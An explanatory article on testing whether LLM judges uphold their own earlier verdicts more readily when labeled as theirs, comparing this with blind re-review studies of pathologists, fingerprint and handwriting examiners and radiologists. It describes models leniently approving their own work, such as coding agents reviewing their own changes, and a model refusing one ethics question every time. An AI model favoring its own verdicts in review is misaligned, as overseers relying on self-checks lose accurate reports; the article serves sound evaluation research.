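# Testing the consistency of AI judgment by having models re-review their own anonymized decisions

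## How the test works and what it measures

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can judge a case, such as an essay to grade or a code change to approve, and give reasons for its verdict. One way to test such a judge is to remove its name from its earlier verdicts and ask the same model whether they are right. The model has no memory of giving them, so an auditor can present the same verdict as the model's own or as another system's and see whether the answer changes.

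A model's judgment is unstable if it approves a case today and rejects it tomorrow. If it confirms a verdict only when the verdict is labeled as its own, it is responding to the label. The test also bears on the harder questions of whether a model recognizes its own writing without a name attached, and whether the reasons it gives had anything to do with how it reached the verdict. The answers matter to developers because they often let a model check its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that write a change to a program and then review it for approval. Medicine and forensic science have a human version of the test, in which experts unknowingly judge their own old cases again, though an expert may remember the case.

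### Memory, chance and turns

An LLM judge may pick the better of two answers, give a score, or decide yes or no, and these forms of verdict can conflict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of 29 tasks, judges often picked a winner between two answers even though their own average scores for the two differed little. An audit has to use one form throughout, and approve or reject is the simplest.

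A model does not remember earlier conversations because its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while people use it. Its only record of a conversation is the text, which the software sends again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so each request has to include the full history. Omitting that history creates a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing from the old one except what the experimenter pastes in. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's confidence in an answer and then asked the question again with no trace of the first answer, which they point out is impossible in experiments on people.

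The test uses fresh contexts so that the experimenter can decide what the model sees about who made the verdict. A fresh context does not by itself improve a review. Tae-Eun Song reported in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) that models found more errors in finished work when they reviewed it in a new session rather than in the one that produced it. But a later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), dropped one run of uncertain origin and found almost no difference in F1, a score that combines errors found with false alarms (28.6% against 27.1%).

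Some disagreement between a model's verdicts is chance. An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If a model puts 80% on "approve" and 20% on "reject" for some case, two runs will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computer arithmetic rounds. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. When two tokens are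 nearly tied, a difference that small can change which one is chosen. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) re-ran recent models as reviewers of scientific papers and found that between zero and five of 24 papers crossed the acceptance threshold, depending on the model.

A chat model can tell who wrote what from the format of the conversation, which it receives as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant. The model is the assistant and ordinarily wrote everything in the assistant turns, so a verdict in one of them looks like its own even if nobody says so. Nothing enforces this, and Anthropic tells its programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. An experimenter can put another system's verdict in an assistant turn, or put the model's own verdict in a user turn as something the user has brought along.

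Researchers often call such planted text a prefill. Anthropic uses the word only for text at the end of the conversation that the model has to continue, which its models after the Claude 4.5 generation don't support. The test only requires a handwritten assistant turn earlier in the conversation, which those models still accept.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) show that whether a model rejects an error can depend heavily on where the error appears. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they repeated the step, character for character, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. The share of runs in which the model openly rejected the error was 23 to 93 percentage points higher with the repeated step, a significant effect in 10 of 12 pairings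 of model and task. Some of the increase may come from the repetition itself, since the baseline showed the error once and the other conditions showed it twice. The samples were small (30 problems per pairing), and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer recent.

### The procedure

The auditor starts with a set of cases, preferably with an answer key, and has the model decide each one in a separate conversation. A script stores the verdicts and the stated reasons, but it may not capture the reasoning that preceded them. For example, Claude's reasoning field comes back empty unless the request asks for a summary.

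Next the auditor removes anything that explicitly identifies the author, including the model's name and phrases that refer back to the earlier conversation, but leaves the writing style unchanged. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that some models can pick out their own text better than chance in some formats, so an anonymized verdict may still contain clues to who wrote it.

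A second model then decides the same cases, and the auditor selects a set of its verdicts, called the foreign verdicts, with the same share correct as the original model's. The original model then reviews the cases again, with a fresh context for each case and condition.

| Condition | What the model sees | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Re-decision | The case alone | Stability, from the match with the first verdict |
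| Re-review, "other" label | The case and its own earlier verdict, presented as another system's | The baseline for the "own" label |
| Re-review, "own" label | The same case and verdict, presented as its own | Attribution, from the change against the "other" label |
| Both re-reviews with foreign verdicts | The case and the second model's verdict, under each label in turn | Origin, from own against foreign verdicts under the same label |

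The test distinguishes a verdict's origin, meaning who produced it, from its attribution, meaning whom the experimenter presents as its author. In everyday use the two go together, because a model that reviews its own work in the same conversation wrote that work and sees it in its own earlier turn. If the review is lenient, the model may be favoring the kind of reasoning it tends to produce, or it may be standing by whatever appears under its name. Only false labels can separate these explanations, so the test has the model review its own verdicts presented as a stranger's and a stranger's verdicts presented as its own.

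The reviewer has to be the same model throughout. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) compared models reviewing corrections to their own drafts with outside models that had not written the drafts. Models from all four families rejected valid corrections to their own drafts at about the same rate, 14% to 18%, while the outside reviewers' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. The comparison for any one family therefore mostly reflected how strict its outside reviewers were, as Guey and Bougault point out.

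The label should say "another AI system" rather than name a real product, because a product's reputation can affect the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rate blog posts under true and false model names. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Gemini also gave its own posts lower scores when they carried its name.

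The wording of the test also needs care. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark run on 25 judges, rephrasing a request without changing its meaning reduced agreement on all four tasks, beyond the judges' ordinary disagreement with themselves. An auditor who writes the label sentence in only one way could mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of authorship. The review question should be neutral too, so "Is this verdict right?" is safer than "Are you sure?" Judges in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) repeated their verdicts reliably, even after a neutral follow-up, but reversed them when a later message challenged them.

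A re-review can show the model the reasons for the earlier verdict along with the verdict itself, which makes the test more like actual oversight. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that visible reasoning misleads a judge in much the same way whether or not the reasoning is the judge's own, so a high uphold rate (the share of earlier verdicts that the model confirms) may only mean that the reasons were persuasive. Running the re-reviews both with and without the reasons would show how much they affect the uphold rate.

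The experimenter can state who wrote a verdict or indicate it by placement, putting the verdict in an assistant turn to present it as the model's own and in the user turn for the "other" condition. Khullar and colleagues found that placement shifted ratings far more than a stated author did, so an audit that only tells the model "you wrote this" may miss most of the effect.

### A worked example

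The numbers in this example are invented, except for one comparison with a real study. A model decides 400 applications and approves 280 (70%). Later, it decides all 400 again in fresh contexts. It again approves 280 in total, and its verdict matches the first one in 336 cases (84%).

That figure needs a correction, because two judges who each approved 70% of cases at random would also agree quite often. Both would approve 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would reject 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58% by chance alone. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

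κ = (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.26 / 0.42 ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The size of the correction for chance depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two LLM judges agreed on 96.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.942. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 36%. With the invented example's 58% chance agreement, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.91.

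Now the model re-reviews its own 400 verdicts under each label, and then the foreign verdicts:

| Share upheld | "Other" label | "Own" label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own verdicts | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Foreign verdicts | 72% | 76% | 4 points |

The auditor shows the model each of its own verdicts under both labels and compares the two answers. The model upholds 308 verdicts under both labels and 20 under neither. It upholds 60 only under the "own" label and 12 only under the "other" label. The paired difference is (60 − 12) / 400, or 12 percentage points. Only the 72 verdicts where the answer changed provide evidence about the label's effect. If the label had no effect, they would split about evenly between the two labels.

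The uncertainty comes from the same counts. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(60 + 12 − 48² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.020

and 1.96 times that is 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 16. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate sets of cases would stretch it to about 7 to 17. Sampling noise produces some of the switches in both directions. It does not push the difference either way, but it widens the interval, and running each condition several times narrows it again.

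Labeling a foreign verdict "yours" also raises the uphold rate, by 4 points, which looks like a general reluctance to contradict anything with that label. The other 8 of the 12 points appear only when the verdict really is the model's own. The 8-point estimate is much less certain than the 12-point one. If the 4-point difference also has a margin of error of about 4 points and the two errors are independent, the combined margin is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and the interval runs from roughly 2 to 14. An audit meant to establish this part of the effect needs more than 400 cases.

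Reading down the table shows the effect of origin. Under the "other" label, the model upholds 80% of its own verdicts and 72% of another model's. This gap may not be favoritism. The model tends to decide a case the same way twice, and the two models make mistakes on different cases, so it will agree with its own old verdicts more often even when both sets are equally accurate. If the verdict is approve or reject, the auditor can remove this effect by keeping only the cases where both models were right or both were wrong. The two verdicts are then identical, so any remaining gap must come from the reasons and the way they are written.

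Two further checks take little extra work. The 12-point difference doesn't show whether the "own" label makes the model lenient or the "other" label makes it harsh, but a re-review with no stated author would. With an answer key, the auditor can also check the 60 verdicts that the model upheld only when they were labeled "own". If most of them were right, the model was too harsh on verdicts labeled "other", and if most were wrong, it was too lenient on those labeled "own".

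### Studies that come close

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run all of these conditions together, though several have run large parts of the test.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections without labels. For each judge, the researchers paired 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost the same. The judge scored each of these again under two labels, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". This design separates the effect of who made a selection from the effect of who the judge was told made it, with the unlabeled scores as a baseline. Scores changed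 with the label but not with the true source.

But a choice of story elements has no right answer and comes with no reasons. The matching also used each judge's own unlabeled scores, which balanced out any preference the judge had for its own selections before the labels were added, so an effect of origin could hardly have appeared. Matching on correctness avoids this problem. The judges scored everything three times, but to average out noise, not to measure stability.

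Kumaran and colleagues had models, chiefly Google's small Gemma 3 12B, choose which of two latitudes belonged to a city and then answer the same question again. The second time, the first answer was either hidden, which comes close to a re-decision, or shown as the model's own. The models tended to stick with an answer they could see, but this tendency disappeared in a further experiment where the researchers said the answer came from a different model. The study therefore covers both labels, own and other, and has a baseline for how often answers change by chance. It doesn't test whether an answer's actual origin matters, because it used no answers from a second model, and the answers were single letters without reasons.

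Khullar and colleagues had ten models review code changes and computer actions, varying origin and attribution separately, but did not have the models judge a case twice from scratch. For verdicts with reasons, the best starting point may be *Who Should Verify?* (2026), in which four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions with a short justification and then reviewed the other three models' answers. The questions have an answer key and come from a set on which models tend to disagree, so uphold rates could vary. None of the study's 24,000 reviews is of a model's own answer. If those reviews count as reviews under the "other" label, the full test would need 8,000 re-decisions, 16,000 reviews of the models' own answers and 24,000 reviews of other models' answers under the "own" label.

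## Blind re-review of experts' own decisions in medicine and forensic science

Researchers in medicine and forensic science have given experts their own old cases, usually without telling them, and counted how often they reached the same verdict. Nearly all of these studies test only re-decision, in which the expert judges the case from scratch without seeing the first verdict. The closest human evidence on re-review comes from clinics where radiologists check their colleagues' reports. The experiment most similar to the AI test's use of false labels had volunteers, not experts, solve logic problems.

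### How often experts repeat a verdict

In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 118 pathologists read the same slides of pigmented skin growths twice, at least eight months apart. The slides were in a new order the second time, and nobody told the pathologists they had seen them before. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, which differ in how much skin a surgeon should remove. On the second reading, pathologists put a slide in the same class as before 67% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.57. Two different pathologists agreed 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

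Pathologists were most consistent at the two ends of the scale. They repeated 77% of their class I diagnoses, which include ordinary moles, and 83% of class V, the thicker invasive melanomas, but only 35% of class II, which covers moderately abnormal moles. Of the 644 readings that began in class II, 227 stayed there, 170 moved down to class I and 182 moved up to class III, where the recommended operation is larger. The same pathologists would probably look more consistent in routine practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose many hard cases. Class I made up a tenth of their slides, compared with 83% of such biopsies at a large American health plan.

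*Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* (Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues, 2010) reports higher agreement for CT scans of the lungs. Four radiologists read the scans of 65 patients with lupus twice, at least six months apart, and the kappas between each radiologist's two readings ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. These values look too high for the counts printed beside them. The most consistent radiologist gave the same verdict, normal or abnormal, on 54 of the 65 scans. With two possible verdicts, that can't produce a kappa above about 0.67, however the 11 disagreements are distributed. The least consistent radiologist gave the same verdict on 44 scans, which limits kappa to about 0.41. Perhaps the published kappas were calculated from the more detailed findings that the radiologists also recorded, such as scarring in a particular part of the lung. The radiologists' initials also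 match those of four of the paper's authors, so they probably knew they would see the scans again.

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, such as one left at a crime scene, with a print taken from a known person. They can identify the person, exclude the person, or call the comparison inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each re-judge 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The researchers deliberately used difficult pairs, and many of the non-matching ones were lookalikes found by searching the FBI's database.

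The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive. Of 265 correct identifications, 236 stayed the same, 20 ended without a conclusion, and 9 became wrong exclusions. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because some verdicts were much more common than others. On randomly chosen pairs from different fingers, examiners gave the same verdict 85.9% of the time, but they had excluded almost three-quarters of those pairs in the first round. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.64.

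Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) used a finer scale in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. Examiners decided whether a known person had written a sample, choosing from "written", "probably written", "no conclusion", "probably not written" and "not written". Each was assigned 100 comparisons over about ten months. Ten were repeats under new numbers, with a median of 70 comparisons between the first look and the second.

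Across 620 repeats, examiners gave the same conclusion 68% of the time and were within one step of their original conclusion 92% of the time. In only 1% of repeats did they conclude "written" on one occasion and "not written" on the other. Two different examiners gave the same conclusion 40.4% of the time, but contradicted each other in only 1.2% of pairings. Most of the disagreement was over how strongly to state a conclusion.

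| Verdict | Gap between readings | Same expert agrees | Different experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin biopsy, five classes (Elmore and colleagues) | 8 months or more | 67% | 55% |
| Fingerprint identification, easier pairs (Ulery and colleagues) | About 7 months | 92% | 85% |
| Fingerprint identification, harder pairs (Ulery and colleagues) | About 7 months | 69% | 55% |
| Handwriting, five conclusions (Hicklin and colleagues) | Median of 70 comparisons | 68% | 40% |

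These rates depend heavily on how many verdicts the expert can choose from and how hard the cases are. A figure like "experts agree with themselves 90% of the time" is therefore a poor benchmark for a model unless the model judges the same cases on the same scale.

Experts also tend to be inconsistent on the same cases they disagree with each other about. Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners on 389 pairs of prints from the same finger. In the first round, the examiners had all agreed about whether an identification was possible for 257 of the pairs, and on the retest someone changed that verdict for only 2 of them. They had disagreed about the other 132, and someone changed their verdict for 44 of those. For pairs from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier verdicts about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. Much of the apparent disagreement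 between experts comes from borderline cases that either of them might have decided differently on another day.

### Which mistakes a second look catches

Experts can make the same decision each time and still be wrong. Elmore and colleagues had a panel of three experienced specialists agree on a reference diagnosis for each slide. When the panel chose class II, the pathologists in the first round chose class I 63% of the time. A re-decision test would not reveal this shared tendency, because a pathologist who always reads such moles as harmless would get a perfect consistency score.

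Ulery and colleagues knew which prints matched, so they could track individual mistakes. They retested 226 false exclusions, cases where an examiner had wrongly ruled out the person who left the print. The same examiners repeated 68 of these errors (30.1%). Of the other 158, only 47 became correct identifications. In the remaining 111, the examiner called the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable. Ulery and colleagues still count all 158 errors as detected, reasonably assuming that a laboratory would investigate two conflicting decisions.

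A colleague working blind would have caught an estimated 81% of the false exclusions, compared with 69.9% for the original examiner. Part of this difference arises because a minority of examiners make a disproportionate share of false exclusions, so a colleague picked at random is likely to make fewer. The retested examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs in the first round. Rechecking every exclusion would reduce that to an estimated 2.7% if examiners checked their own work and 1.7% if a colleague did it blind. False identifications were too rare for a similar comparison. Examiners made six in the first round and repeated none of the four that were retested.

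When handwriting examiners judged the same comparisons twice, they wrongly answered "written" (meaning the same person wrote both samples) 20 times at first and repeated the error in 8 of those cases (40%). Across the whole study, a second examiner reproduced such an error only 7.9% of the time. However, the two rates come from different mixes of samples. Twins' handwriting was involved in 14 of the 20 initial errors and 7 of the 8 repeated ones. One examiner with an unusually high error rate made 3 of the 8 repeated errors.

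The twins do show how self-checking can fail. Misleading evidence can lead the same person to the same error twice, and the person may feel no doubt. The worst pair of samples produced 23 false "written" conclusions, and in 19 of them the examiner had rated the comparison easy or very easy. A process that re-reviewed only the cases rated difficult would have missed most of these errors.

### Old verdicts with misleading background

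Ulery and colleagues kept background information from their examiners, but an earlier experiment deliberately supplied it. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave experts prints that those same experts had matched to suspects in the past, this time with a context suggesting that the prints did not match.

Charlton, who supervised a police fingerprint laboratory in the UK, was certain that examiners would stand by their matches and urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. Five experts then re-examined matches they had made five years earlier, without knowing it was a test. Only one still called the prints a match, The Psychologist reported. Three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

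Five people are a very small sample, and the reported results include no group that saw its old prints again without the misleading context. The later retest by Ulery and colleagues offers a rough substitute. Examiners in that retest dropped 11% of their identifications, and at that rate the chance that at least four out of five would do so is below 1 in 1,000. For comparisons they found difficult, they dropped 31%, which raises the chance to about 3%. The misleading context therefore probably caused most of the changed decisions, although the comparison mixes different examiners and different prints.

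PsyBlog's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* describes Dror and Charlton's follow-up, in which six experts again received cases they had decided five years before. Four of them contradicted an earlier judgment of their own. Ordinary inconsistency can produce a result like that. An expert who has a 10% chance of changing each verdict has a 57% chance of changing at least one in a set of eight. In the handwriting study, only one of the 47 examiners who completed all ten repeats gave the same conclusion every time. Counting the verdicts that changed is therefore more informative than counting the experts who ever changed one, and the same applies to an audit that compares several models.

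In Dror's first experiment, the context moved experts away from declaring a match. *Testing Potential Contextual Bias Effects During Verification Stage* (2009), a study of how examiners check each other's work, found the same effect in experts and a stronger one in laypeople. Neither result shows that context leads an expert to match an innocent person's print. PsyBlog describes evidence of bias toward a match, but it comes from students, who were more likely to see a match between ambiguous prints after looking at gruesome crime scene photos.

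### Reviewing a colleague's report

In everyday practice, reviewers usually know what the first expert decided. Ulery and colleagues note that this is typical when one fingerprint examiner verifies another's work, though some agencies also use blind verification. The most common form of peer review in North American radiology is a program called RADPEER. A radiologist reading a patient's new scan looks back at an older one and scores the report a colleague wrote about it. A score of 1 means agreement, and a score of 4 means the colleague missed something a radiologist should almost always catch.

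O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, tested a form of radiology peer review in which software chose cases at random, skipping any that the reviewer had originally reported. Reviewers agreed with the earlier report in 99.1% of 1,705 cases and found a clinically significant discrepancy in 10. Earlier studies of the same scoring system had found agreement between 95.6% and 97.1%. When radiologists read the same images blind, by contrast, disagreement can reach 30% or more.

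Seeing the report may explain part of that gap. O'Keeffe and colleagues mention radiologists' reluctance to criticize colleagues, and cite a program in which some reviewers gave a score of 1 and then criticized the report in a written comment. But everyday scans are also more often normal than the ones researchers select, which leaves less to disagree about, since most disagreements concern an abnormality that the first radiologist missed. Separating the two explanations would require reviewing the same scans with and without the report, which this trial did not do. If a model upheld 99% of its decisions, that rate would be just as hard to interpret unless the model also decided the same cases again without seeing its first decisions.

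Reviewers don't agree very well on how bad a mistake is, either. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which several specialists rescored 25 cases that reviewers had already scored as significant discrepancies. Their agreement was not much better than chance, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.20. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' own trial, a committee judged all ten significant discrepancies to be real errors, but it wasn't blind, because it knew why it had been given the cases.

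Knowing how a case turned out can bias a reviewer in the opposite direction, toward finding fault. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a survey of research on radiologists' mistakes, describes a 1993 study of patients whose breast cancer had shown up on a mammogram. Reviewers who read the patients' earlier mammograms blind found signs of cancer in 41%, while reviewers who knew about the later findings saw signs in 75%.

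Some of the additional signs were presumably real, since a faint trace is easier to see when the reader knows where to look, which the first radiologist did not. A hospital that judged its radiologists by the informed reading would count nearly twice as many missed cancers as one that used the blind reading. RADPEER reviewers also have a little of this hindsight, because they see the new scan next to the old one, yet they still agreed with almost all of the original readings. An AI audit should therefore hide the answer key and any later outcome from the reviewing model.

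### One's own argument under a stranger's name

None of these studies varied who had supposedly reached the verdict under review. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) came close to this with volunteers recruited online. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining why. They then saw each problem again with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their own answer.

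On the fourth problem, the researchers presented the volunteer's own answer and argument as a stranger's, and showed a different answer on the screen as the volunteer's. They borrowed this trick from research on whether people notice when someone alters their choices.

Among the people who did not report noticing the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%. In both experiments, people rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong (66% and 69%) than when it was right (41% and 43%).

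In the second experiment, volunteers first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Only 23 changed their answer, while 141 kept it. They were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). Writing an argument did not help them tell good answers from bad ones, but later reading their own argument, presented as a stranger's, apparently did.

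These figures leave out about half of the participants. When the researchers described the switch afterwards, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed it. Some of them probably hadn't, since only 32% and 40% of those who said so could identify which problem it involved. Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed, to be sure that the remaining participants had believed the argument was a stranger's.

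That choice makes the label believable but leaves a group with a higher share of wrong answers than the full sample, because people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch (64% against 41% in the first experiment, and 61% against 30% in the second). People reject arguments for wrong answers more often, but restoring the original mix of right and wrong answers lowers the rejection rates only slightly, to about 53% and 54%.

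A harder problem is that the people who noticed the argument was their own may have remembered it better because they believed it more firmly, and they might have accepted it no matter whose it was said to be. Of all participants, 25% and 29% rejected their own argument without noticing that it was theirs. The experiments show that many people will do this, but not that most would.

The switch also changed two things at once, attributing a volunteer's argument to a stranger and telling the volunteer that they had chosen a different answer. Volunteers who rejected the argument may simply have been standing by that supposed choice. This matters little for what Trouche and colleagues were testing, the theory that people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, but it makes the effect of authorship alone hard to measure.

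It also makes the improvement in the volunteers' answers look larger than it was. In the first experiment, the share of correct answers on the switched problem rose from 41% to 62%. But the researchers had attributed the right answer to everyone who had chosen a wrong one, and a wrong answer to everyone who had chosen the right one. If all the volunteers had kept the answer attributed to them, 59% would have been correct without any reasoning.

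The volunteers rejected 66% of bad arguments and 41% of good ones. This gap is better evidence, because unquestioning loyalty to the attributed answer would have affected both kinds equally. But the volunteers may have solved the problem again instead of weighing the argument. An AI audit can avoid the main confound by changing only the label and not telling the model what it decided before.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

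Researchers leave months between two readings because an expert may remember the case. For fingerprints, the length of the gap seems to matter little. Ulery and colleagues also asked examiners whether latent prints were good enough to support an identification. Examiners repeated their judgment 92.2% of the time when they saw the same print again after a median of seven days, and 89.7% of the time after seven months. Written arguments may be easier to remember than fingerprints. Trouche's volunteers had written theirs only minutes earlier, and about half said they noticed the switch.

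A model in a fresh context needs no gap between readings, so the full test is practical for models as it never was for people. Elmore and colleagues had one set of glass slides for each group of pathologists, and only one person could use a set at a time. Collecting the data took more than three years, and one set was lost in the mail. With a model, an auditor can run every condition on every case within a day. The model's weights also stay the same between readings, whereas a pathologist may have learned something in eight months.

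Even after a reset, a model may recognize its own decision by its style. A fingerprint examiner's verdict is a single category, which doesn't reveal who chose it, but a model's verdict usually comes with written reasons. St. Amand and colleagues found that some models can recognize their own text better than chance. Trouche and colleagues asked their volunteers whether they had noticed anything and set aside those who said yes. An auditor can ask a model the same question, but familiar phrasing could have affected its review even if it says no.

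The largest difference is who does the second reading. Blind verification works well in a fingerprint laboratory partly because the second examiner is a different person, with different weaknesses. A company may run a thousand copies of one model, but they all have the same weights, so asking another copy for a second opinion is closer to giving the original examiner the same prints again.

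## How often a model repeats its own decision

The match rate is how often a model reaches the same verdict when it decides a case again, and it is the baseline for the rest of the audit. If a model re-reviews an old verdict by deciding the case again and upholding the verdict only when the two agree, its uphold rate will equal its match rate. In the invented example of 400 applications, the match rate was 84%, but the model upheld 92% of its verdicts under the "own" label and 80% under the "other" label. On balance, the "own" label made the model uphold verdicts it would not have reached again, while the "other" label made it reject verdicts it would have reached again.

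Without the baseline, an auditor could also mistake random variation for self-correction. A model that overturns 16% of its own verdicts on review might change just as many if it were simply given the original task again.

### Repeat rates in recent studies

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open-weight models the same judging tasks three times with the same prompts. One task came from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which the judge compares two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. On average, any two of its runs agreed in at most 74% of cases, because when the three verdicts weren't all the same, at most one of the three possible pairs matched.

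Yes-or-no questions gave steadier results in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), in which five models each answered 60 short dilemmas three times at temperature zero. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times in 85% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% and GPT-5 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, though Claude refused one case every time. Llama said yes to only 17% of the questions, compared with 39% to 44% for the other models. This may partly explain its consistency, since answers that lean heavily one way match more often by chance.

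Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested more recent models on a task closer to everyday use. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 150 patient questions about breathing problems, then repeated the questions about ten days later in new conversations. The answers were free text, so physicians compared each pair and called it consistent if the patient would probably do the same thing after reading either answer. ChatGPT's answers were consistent for 94.0% of the questions, Gemini's for 89.3% and Grok's for 84.7%. The two answers contradicted each other outright on one question for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok.

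Xiao and colleagues used the companies' public websites, where they could not set the temperature or see which version of a model was answering. Some of the changed answers may therefore have come from an unannounced update between the two rounds.

As with the human experts, these rates can't be compared across different tasks and scales. A model is also less likely to give the same verdict three times than twice. Nor does a single match rate show which cases change. Two runs will match in 90% of cases if a model gives its preferred verdict 94.7% of the time on every case, or if it always gives the same verdict on 80% of cases and chooses between two verdicts at random on the rest. Ten runs would distinguish these models, because the first would be unanimous on 58% of cases and the second on 80%. The second pattern is much easier to manage, since an auditor can find the unstable cases and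 send them to a person.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Kappa treats every change of verdict as equally serious. This suits approve or reject, but on a scale of 0 to 1,000 a change of one point should count for less than a change of 500. For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases and not from differences between runs:

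ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between runs)

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Across all 12 models, the variance between essays was 14,552 and the variance between runs was 1,877, so the formula gives 14,552 / 16,429, or 0.89.

The coefficient depends on the essays as well as on the judges. If the same judges had scored essays whose quality varied half as widely, the variance between essays would have been a quarter as large (3,638) and the coefficient would have fallen to 0.66, even though the judges' typical random error would still have been about 43 points per score.

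The ICC can also be high when every item changes category. Suppose a model scores ten essays and gives each score from 1 to 10 once. On the second run, the essays that got 1 and 2 swap scores, as do those that got 3 and 4, and so on up the scale. Kappa is slightly below zero because no essay keeps its score, but the ICC is about 0.94 because each change is small compared with the spread of the scores. The effect on pass/fail results depends on the pass mark. If it is 5, no result changes, but if it is 6, one essay goes from fail to pass and another from pass to fail.

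Krippendorff's alpha can take either view. It compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the cases:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts toward alpha. For the ten essays, alpha is −0.06 if every change counts the same and 0.94 if each change is weighted by the square of its size. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which weighting it uses. Alpha also works with any number of runs and with missing verdicts, which helps when the script cannot read some of the model's answers.

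Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated alpha across their three runs. On MT-Bench, Qwen gave the same verdict every time in 61.3% of cases and had an alpha of 0.56. The other two judges had alphas of 0.51 and 0.27. On a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article, the three judges' alphas were 0.79, 0.63 and 0.33. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8, and none of the judges reached that on either task.

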